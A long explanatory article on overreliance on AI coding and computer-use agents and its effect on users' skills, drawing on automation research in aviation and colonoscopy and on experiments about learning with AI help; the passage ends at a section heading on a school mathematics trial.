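# Overreliance on AI agents in coding, computer and creative work, and its effect on users' skills

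## What changes when an agent does the work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions itself, such as editing files, running programs or clicking through websites. Coding agents write, run and change software. Computer-use agents operate a browser or a desktop as a person would. Other agents produce reports, images or video from a short brief. Delegation means handing a task to an agent, whether or not the person checks the result.

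People who delegate work to an agent spend less time on it and see less of it. This raises two worries. The first is overreliance, which means accepting an agent's work with less checking than its error rate and the stakes justify. The second is that people who stop doing a kind of work may get worse at it, or may never become good at it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, treating overreliance as a failure of judgment on a single occasion and using "overdependence" for a lasting pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other, and both can erode skill.

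The amount of work people can hand to AI agents has grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the November 2026 update found some abilities still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Results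 are uneven within technical work too. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, in which agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. An agent's success on one task is therefore a poor guide to whether users can safely leave the next one unsupervised.

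### One job, three tools

A researcher might have a year of daily temperature readings from twelve field stations, with one spreadsheet per station. She needs a script (a short program) to merge them into one clean table. The spreadsheets use different date formats, two have temperatures in Fahrenheit, and several contain −999 where a sensor failed.

Autocomplete suggests the next line or function as a programmer types, and she can accept it with a keystroke. This saves her typing and some recall of syntax, but she still decides what the script should do first, opens the spreadsheets, runs the code and works out why it crashed.

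A chat assistant answers in text and leaves the user to carry out the steps. She describes her spreadsheets, gets thirty lines of code back, pastes them into her editor, corrects the file names and runs the script. When it crashes while reading a date, she looks at that row and asks the assistant about it. She no longer writes most of the code, but unless she uploads the spreadsheets, she has to find out what is in them before she can ask anything useful.

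A user may give an agent one instruction and do nothing more until the task is finished. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a different control problem from code completion, where the tool suggests a single function for a programmer to accept. An agent edits several files, runs commands and revises its plan before the user sees a proposed change.

### The session, stage by stage

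The researcher opens a coding agent in the folder that holds the spreadsheets and asks it to merge them into one table, make the dates and units consistent, and add tests. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for the company's coding agent, users don't need to specify which files to read or which commands to run. So she no longer splits the job into steps or has to open the spreadsheets to describe them, and she may never learn that a value of −999 means a broken sensor.

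Next, the researcher can make a plan. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw how they supervise. In the planning stage, these developers wrote down goals, limits and criteria for success, often revising the text with the AI until they were satisfied. The researcher can still do a good deal of thinking at this stage, or she can skip it and leave the agent to guess what she hasn't specified.

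Then the agent works through a chain of actions. Anthropic describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying, which can run to dozens of actions. For the temperature data the chain might go like this:

1. List the files and read a few rows of each.
2. Write a first version of the script and run it.
3. Read the error message when it crashes on a date.
4. Change the line that reads dates and run the script again.
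5. Write tests, run them and fix whatever fails.

With a chat assistant, the researcher would have looked at the data after the crash in step 3. An agent handles the crash in seconds, and she doesn't see it unless she is watching. She may not approve each step either, because many agents have an auto-approve setting that lets them act without asking permission each time. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before editing files or running shell commands. In current versions, however, interactive terminal sessions start by default in a mode where an automated classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. The developers in the study by Park and colleagues alternated between monitoring the agent and waiting. One said they did other work or watched YouTube while they waited.

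The agent returns a result when it judges the task complete. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes this result as "something it believes works". The researcher reads a summary that lists twelve merged files, 4,380 rows and passes on all the tests, which the agent wrote along with the script.

Acceptance is the last stage and the one she controls most. She can read the diff (a line-by-line display of what changed), run the script on a station she knows well, or just say yes. These choices look the same from outside. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a log containing only accept-or-reject decisions gives no evidence that anyone told good output from bad. If she finds a problem, she can prompt the agent again or fix the code by hand.

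Park and colleagues adapted Sheridan's framework for how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. Its last stage is Learn, in which supervisors improve their own understanding. In the new version, this stage became Update Assets, in which developers write the lesson into a file that the agent reads next time. This helps the agent in its next session but doesn't ensure that the developer remembers the lesson. The developers in the study had at least three years' experience and settled habits of review, so it describes careful supervision, not how often typical users supervise this carefully.

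Now suppose one station writes the day before the month. It records 3 April as 03/04, which the script reads as 4 March. When the day is above 12, the script gets the date right because only one interpretation is possible. In total, 132 of that station's 365 readings have the wrong date, yet the script doesn't crash, no rows are missing or duplicated, and every test passes. This is a silent defect, an error in an agent's work that the visible checks do not reveal.

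### Four outcomes that people confuse

"Did the agent help?" has at least four answers in this case.

- Task completion: does the researcher have a correct, merged table?
- Comprehension: does she understand this script well enough to explain, correct or extend it?
- Transferable skill: could she clean a different dataset next year, with no agent?
- Error detection: would she notice the swapped dates?

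Whether the task gets done, how well the user understands the result, whether she can spot errors in it and whether she could do such work herself can each change while the other three stay the same. If last spring's agent failed on her spreadsheets and this autumn's agent succeeds, and she reads no code either time, only completion has changed. If she spends half an hour going through the finished script until she can explain every line, her comprehension rises. But the table is the same, she still could not write such a script from scratch, and she still misses the swapped dates because nobody told her which date format that station uses. If a colleague then tells her the format, she can spot the defect by plotting the readings by month, without understanding any more code than before. And if she delegates every new cleaning job for two years while continuing to use and reread this one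 script, her general ability may fade even though she knows the script, has good reason to trust the table and can still recognise a bad date.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) also separates learning, meaning skills that generalise, from understanding, meaning whether users can reason about and work with their own code. Comprehension and error detection are harder to separate. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measures comprehension by planting errors in code and counting how many a participant finds. That is a sensible proxy when the planted errors are errors of logic, but we would learn little from it about the date problem, which depends on knowing the station.

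Cognitive debt is the gap between the understanding a person or team has of their work and the understanding they need. Oertel and colleagues tie the individual form to a specific task, which explains why the debt can go unnoticed. The researcher needs very little understanding to rerun her script, but she needs much more when a thirteenth station joins with a new file format and the agent gets it wrong. She may then spend more time working out the code than the agent saved her.

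Relying on an agent can hinder skill formation, which means gaining an ability that carries over to new tasks, or cause skill decay, which means losing an ability through lack of practice. A first-year student who delegates cleaning the temperature data misses a chance to learn a skill he doesn't have. The researcher has ten years of practice and probably won't lose the skill in an afternoon. An hour-long experiment can therefore detect a failure to learn, but detecting decay requires following experienced people for months and comparing their performance with their own earlier results. Both kinds of study need an unassisted test, taken after the AI help is removed, because otherwise the score mostly reflects the agent's ability.

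None of this makes delegation harmful in itself. Delegation is a form of cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to reduce the thinking a task demands. People do the same whenever they put an appointment in a calendar.

### When skipping a check is overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behavior, distinct from how much a person trusts the system. Underreliance, its opposite, can also do harm, as when a researcher rejects a good script and spends two days writing a worse one. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reduces the choice to three actions: doing the task alone, accepting the AI's answer unchecked, and using the answer but verifying it. In that model, collective overreliance appears when a population stops verifying answers and accepts them unchecked.

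A common definition counts a case as overreliance when the user adopts an output that turns out to be wrong. This makes the verdict depend partly on luck. Someone who never checks looks fine until the first error, and someone who checks carefully but misses a subtle defect looks negligent. It seems better to ask whether a check was worth making, given what the user could have known at the time. A small calculation does this. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from any study. Checking pays when

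p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the work contains an error, d the chance that a check finds it, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of checking. Let p be 0.02, d be 0.4, L be 500 minutes of later repair and c be 5 minutes. The expected return is 0.02 × 0.4 × 500 = 4 minutes, less than the 5 it costs. On these numbers the researcher may skip the check, and doing so is justified delegation.

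If reading the code also preserves skill that will save her 2 minutes later, the total benefit is 6 minutes and the check is worth doing. A small benefit to skill can change the decision, but it is easy to leave out because she spends the time today and benefits some time next year.

The stakes also affect whether reading the script is worthwhile. If the table feeds a published paper and a mistake would lose the user 5,000 minutes, the return on reading the script is 40 minutes, and accepting it unread is plainly overreliance. Whether a mistake can be undone matters for the same reason. Claude Code saves a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can easily undo a bad edit, but Anthropic warns that these checkpoints do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases.

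People seem to respond to quantities like these. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes studies in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable. Designers can also deliberately raise c, in the hope of raising d and preserving some skill. One way is to add a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes users think before they can see or accept an AI's answer, for instance by asking the researcher to predict the row count first.

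The calculation's main weakness is that d depends on skills that delegation may reduce. If the researcher's skills decline and d, her chance of finding an error, falls from 0.4 to 0.2, a check saves 2 minutes instead of 4. She then has less reason to check, and checking less gives her less practice. Each decision to skip a check can be sensible, but many such decisions can leave her unable to supervise the agent.

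### Vibe coding

Accepting an agent's code without reading it is best known as "vibe coding", a term that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined in a social media post in February 2025. He described a way of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change, stopped reading diffs and pasted error messages back without comment until the program mostly worked. He recommended it for throwaway weekend projects.

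The term soon spread to almost any programming with AI. Within weeks, the software developer Willison (2025) objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, reserving the term for building software with a language model and not reviewing the code. His own rule for serious work was to commit no code that he could not explain to someone else, which required him to understand it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, later complained that the label still covered both weekend hacks and disciplined workflows under human oversight. The narrow meaning is the useful one here because it describes a behaviour. That behaviour can be reasonable for a personal tool whose bugs hurt nobody else, since L is small and checking is rarely worth the effort.

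Even experts can review less of an agent's work once it has become reliable. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), Willison admits that he no longer reviews every line, even in production software. He compares the agent to another team in a large company, whose code he would use without reading until something broke. But he notes that an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to protect, and he worries that each unmonitored success makes him more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment. Researchers on older automated systems call this automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it has usually worked.

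The worry seems justified, given the illustrative numbers. If the error rate rises to 5%, a check takes 5 minutes and saves 10 on average, so users ought to check. But if errors are independent, more than a third of users would still get twenty flawless jobs in a row (0.95 to the twentieth power is about 0.36). Users who have stopped checking will count even more jobs as flawless, because they will miss silent defects such as the swapped dates.

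## What research on automation in aviation and medicine found

Psychologists were studying complacency in cockpits and control rooms decades before people could delegate tasks to AI agents. In airliners and chemical plants, automatic systems kept altitudes, temperatures or pressures steady while a person stood by to take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this arrangement tends to go wrong, and people who write about AI agents still use her argument.

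### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Designers automate whatever they can specify. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, plus the duty of watching the machine.
2. The operator therefore takes over mainly when something has gone wrong. Unusual conditions call for unusual actions, so the job now demands more skill than it did before.
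3. Skill depends on use. Timing and fine control deteriorate without practice, and people struggle to recall what they rarely need. They build working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens.
4. Automation has removed most of those occasions. Someone who was an expert years ago, and has watched a screen since, may be a beginner again on the day the alarm sounds.

Better automation therefore requires fewer interventions but more operator training. Bainbridge called this perhaps the final irony. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later operators would not have.

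Besides long-term skill, the operator loses a sense of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense. An operator who responds to an alarm doesn't have it and must act on very little information. The researcher with the temperature data is in a similar position if she first opens her script on the day it breaks.

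Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it.

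She proposed modest remedies, such as having operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody foresaw. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even when a faster method exists.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is an argument supported by scattered findings, and it gives no estimate of how quickly skills fade or how much monitoring suffers. But it contains two testable claims: people monitor reliable automation badly, and experienced people lose skills they no longer use.

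### Complacency and automation bias

Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues tested the claim about monitoring in the early 1990s. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored an automated system for detecting engine faults. They had to spot the faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between better and worse periods for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with the constant system were catching far fewer of the missed faults than the other group. When monitoring was their only task, people did it well with either system.

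So the volunteers could detect the faults, but they had stopped looking at the gauges because doing so took time from the tracking and fuel tasks and had rarely revealed a problem. Some of that neglect is reasonable, since each check had a low expected benefit. People learn to stop checking a system that performs steadily, because they have less reason to look than when its performance varies. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this pattern in a computer simulation of the operator. It also reproduces the benefit of a known remedy, handing the task back to the person from time to time.

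A related problem is automation bias, in which people rely on an automated aid's advice instead of searching and judging for themselves. This can lead to errors of omission, such as a doctor overlooking a growth because the software didn't mark it, and errors of commission, such as removing healthy tissue because the software marked it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias and traced both to how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Automation bias also affects experts, and training, instructions and working in a team don't reliably prevent it.

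Expertise presumably still helps people who check, because they can recognize a fault, but it does less to ensure that they check. The condition about competing tasks also matters for agents, because people delegate largely so that they can do something else. The developers Park and colleagues observed did other work or watched videos while their agents ran, which is close to the situation in which Parasuraman's volunteers did worst. However, the laboratory systems failed far more often than most industrial automation, so these experiments are better evidence of the mechanism than of how often it causes harm.

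### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots into a NASA flight simulator and took the automation away piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. All of them had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two said they still practised, even sometimes, with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make.)

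The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. Flying the arrival by hand on basic instruments, they deviated from 1 of 48 assigned courses and 5 of 48 altitudes. Their error rates on the arrival did not differ significantly from those with the autopilot on. They were rusty at some tasks, especially holding speed after an abandoned landing, but few of their errors mattered operationally.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues switched off the flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. None of them had kept practising this. All but one could still tune the equipment, but the pilots lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping the picture of a flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work". Seven of the 16 pilots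 misjudged when to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and only one completed the exercise without an error of this sort.

The researchers also made some instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have warned the crew. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But when an altimeter lagged, only 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed together, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of them set it off four or more times. The pilots were much better at noticing a problem than at working out what it was. Those who said they practised interpreting puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines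 rehearse only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked each pilot whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow along while the computer flies, and lose them if they "set it and forget it". If so, supervising automation can be a form of practice. But this is a correlation among 16 people, and weaker pilots may have been more prone to mind-wandering.

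A more basic limitation is that Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots from less automated aircraft. The study shows which skills were weak, but it's an inference that the pilots had lost them. The inference is fairly good, because a 1971 experiment that did have a baseline found the same pattern. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills held up well, but cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

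*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team, who followed accountants after their firm no longer had its automated accounting software, which did not use AI. The accountants had relied on the software for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Accounting is closer than flying to the work an AI agent does, but the study covers only one group of people.

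### The colonoscopy studies

Researchers have looked hardest for skill decay caused by AI in colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

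In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied records from four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced AI software to help detect polyps, which they then used on some days but not others. The main analysis compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged over 27 years of experience.

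A drop of six percentage points in three months is large, and the result drew wide attention. But the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the software from other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the later period may have differed in ways the records don't capture, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which would also happen if those starting rates had been high partly by luck. Budzyń and colleagues raise all of these possibilities.

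In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with the 28.4% they had found without it in the earlier period. Trials of such software usually show a gain of about eight percentage points. If the doctors had got worse only when working without the AI, their rate with it should have risen above 28.4%. A change in the patients would lower the rates both with and without the AI, as would a decline in the doctors' skills that the software only partly made up for. The data can't be used to distinguish these explanations, and the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment.

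Budzyń and colleagues also use these figures to argue that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse on days without it, trials that compare AI days with non-AI days will exaggerate its benefit. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system largely avoids this problem because it compared whole facilities. According to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, detection rose by four points where the software was available and fell slightly where it wasn't. This is good evidence that the tool helps doctors while they have it, but it doesn't show how those doctors would perform without it.

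Even if the Polish decline is real, lack of practice may not explain it. The doctors kept doing colonoscopies without AI throughout, and these made up nearly half of their examinations in the later period. Someone with 27 years' experience seems unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like under those conditions. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the software, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping. If so, the doctors lost a habit of attention, which they could presumably regain faster than a lost skill.

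A Norwegian trial fits this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The six experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%, with no significant change. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate after it was removed, 36.3%, was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences in the patients. Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after AI was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without it, so a real decline may have been temporary.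 Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both papers, told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

The Norwegian result has its own weaknesses as a rebuttal. Its measure excludes the smallest polyps, where a lapse in attention might show up first. The experienced doctors did no better with the software, and people who never relied on a tool have little to lose when it is removed. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have masked a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

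The longest study comes from a single Japanese centre. As *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises it, 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In the unassisted examinations, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve and the others showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors, while noting that developers of the software were among the researchers. (It also describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced doctors, which is wrong, since all 19 were experienced.)

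*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to the Japanese study, interprets the data less favourably. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the examinations without AI, which the letter attributes to the software drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study matched patients but did not randomise them, so the two groups may still have differed. But the letter identifies a problem with all of this research, since a detection rate can hold steady or rise while doctors get worse at finding what matters most.

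Together, these studies make a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look less likely than the Polish figures first suggested. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. A short-lived drop in attention when the software is off remains plausible.

### Offloading and effortful practice

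The pilots and doctors had learned their work before automation arrived. Knowing why effort matters for memory helps explain what happens to someone who is still learning.

Psychologists who study learning distinguish how well people perform during practice from how much they retain afterwards, and the two often differ. Students who close the book and try to recall a chapter feel less fluent than students who reread it, yet they usually remember more a week later. The psychologist Robert Bjork called obstacles that improve learning in this way "desirable difficulties". The effort of retrieving an answer or working it out helps fix it in memory. Not every difficulty helps, and a programmer who spends an hour looking for a missing semicolon may learn very little from it.

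Bainbridge cited research showing that people remember information better the more they have processed its meaning. She wondered how much operators would learn about an automated plant from a display so well designed that they never had to think about what it showed. The best display for quick reactions might be a poor one for teaching operators what they need to know in an emergency.

In cognitive offloading, people deliberately reduce their mental effort. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants, that tested how this affects memory. Participants copied patterns and could look back at the original instead of holding it in memory. Those who offloaded more did better on the task but worse on a later surprise memory test. When participants had to offload but knew a test was coming, the memory impairment almost disappeared.

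People who had another reason to remember could do so while using the aid, so it removed the need to learn but did not itself prevent learning. This suggests that people who use an agent may learn much more from a session if they expect to explain the code to a colleague. The result is hopeful but narrow. Remembering a pattern for a few minutes is very different from being able to write a program, and people who know they will be tested may memorise an answer without practising how to produce it. Habitual use may also have different effects from a single session. Oertel and colleagues cite another study that linked regular use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory.

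The finding also affects how to read experiments on AI and learning. Oertel and colleagues did not warn participants about a comprehension task, so that they wouldn't study the code unusually hard. A surprise test like this estimates what people pick up when they have no reason to learn. It will tend to overstate how much learning is lost by a student who knows there will be an exam without AI.

### What carries over to AI agents

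Bainbridge's steps describe agents quite well, as the blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* argues for office work that agents do while a person watches. The agent takes the routine cases, and the user gets the ones it can't handle. The pilot study suggests that this puts at risk the skills used to supervise a coding agent, which are almost entirely keeping track of where things stand, deciding what should come next and diagnosing faults. The pilots did badly at these kinds of task, and the hand-eye skills they retained have no important counterpart in supervising an agent.

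The colonoscopy findings apply less directly to AI agents. A doctor using AI still holds the instrument and examines every stretch of bowel, so the software is closer to autocomplete than to an agent. Someone who delegates a whole task to an agent gives up far more practice than those doctors did. That is a reason to expect larger effects from agents, but the colonoscopy findings don't show them.

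An autopilot does a fixed task, and the pilot can check it by comparing the altimeter with the assigned altitude. When an agent merges twelve spreadsheets, it chooses among many acceptable ways of doing so, and no instrument shows whether the result is right. The user has to know enough about the work to judge it, so losing skill may weaken supervision more than it would in a cockpit.

This difference also complicates the finding about steady reliability. The variable system kept Parasuraman's volunteers alert, but they could see a fault the system had missed by looking at the gauge. Agents' uneven results may not keep users alert in the same way, because an erratic agent looks steady to a user who misses silent defects such as the swapped dates.

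In some respects agent users are better off than pilots. They can usually stop, undo a change and spend an afternoon finding out what went wrong, so slow recall matters less. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't short of time. But Casner and colleagues note that pilots who go six months without flying on instruments aren't allowed to do so again until they requalify. Most people who supervise agents face no such rule.

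Users can also ask an agent to explain its work, which operators could not ask of a control system in 1983. This partly meets Bainbridge's condition that a person must be able to follow the computer's decisions. But the explanation may be wrong, so the user has to check it too. It may also be so easy to read that the user remembers little of it, which was Bainbridge's worry about displays. The user also has to think of the question. If the researcher asked how the script had read the dates from each station, the answer might well reveal the mistake, but she has little reason to ask when all twelve files have merged and every test passes.

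## Experiments on learning new skills with AI help

Researchers can run a trial to find out how AI help affects people who are still learning a skill. They randomly assign some learners to practise with AI help and others to practise without it, then give everyone the same test without AI. This avoids the main weakness of the Polish colonoscopy study, which had no comparison group.

In some experiments, people who had AI help learned less of a new skill than people who didn't. In others they learned more, or there was no difference. The effect seems to depend largely on how much people would have learned from practising on their own.

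### Learning a programming library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the trial that most closely resembles the work people now delegate to coding agents. They recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library (ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

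The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered concepts, reading code and debugging, but not writing code.

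The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010), with an effect size of 0.738 (Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores). If scores followed a bell curve, the average programmer without AI would have beaten about three-quarters of those with it.

Both the paper and Anthropic's summary describe the AI group's score as 17% lower, meaning 17 percentage points, or about a quarter lower in relative terms. The gap may be slightly smaller, because the paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points.

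The AI group saved only about two minutes on average, and the difference was not significant. Some participants in that group spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask the assistant. In an earlier pilot, the AI users had been clearly faster, but many people without AI had got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study, and most of the speed advantage disappeared.

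The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Many of the extra errors came from misusing Trio, for example by calling a background function without waiting for its result. To fix such an error, a programmer has to understand an idea that was on the quiz. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving these errors themselves. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by experimentally varying the number of errors.

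### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its 26 members into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
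| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The twelve in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. This difference does not prove that people can use AI freely and still learn as long as they ask it to explain things.

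But nobody assigned the programmers to these patterns. Someone who asks conceptual questions may be more curious or more able, and might have done well on the quiz anyway. The people who kept asking the AI to debug their code were the slowest and scored lowest, but we would also expect that of people who were struggling from the start. The 86% is the average of two people. Anthropic's summary says the analysis doesn't establish a causal link between the patterns and learning.

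People who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but their quiz scores were about the same. This suggests that retyping code does little to help people learn.

### Getting answers and giving up

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured both whether people succeeded and whether they kept trying. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each.

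In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, some of them had an assistant built on GPT-5 that already had the solutions, so they could get an answer by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem. Because wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues took skipping as a sign that someone had given up.

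On those last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. The AI group skipped 20% and the control group 11%.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying answers. The AI group kept 185 of its 191 members and the control group kept 120 of 163, so the people left in the AI group may have been weaker at fractions to begin with.

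The second experiment fixed this with a pretest that everyone took without AI. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that was removed before the test, in case the sudden change of screen itself discouraged people. Among 667 recruits, the gap in accuracy shrank to six points (71% with AI, 77% in the control group), and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer significant. The third experiment gave 201 people reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. Accuracy was 76% in the AI group and 89% in the control group. The AI group skipped 8% of the questions and the control group 1%. The AI group was less accurate in all three experiments, but the evidence that it gave up more often is less consistent.

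In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. All these groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was only three easy problems and would not have been a good measure of diligence. The 37 people who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group, although neither group had used AI. This suggests that people who turn down easy help are unusual to begin with, which is a reason to be careful with any comparison between kinds of user.

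Liu and colleagues suggest that after people get a few instant answers, working alone starts to feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. A simpler explanation for the AI group's lower accuracy is that the control group had just solved several similar problems, while much of the AI group had copied answers.

### A school mathematics trial

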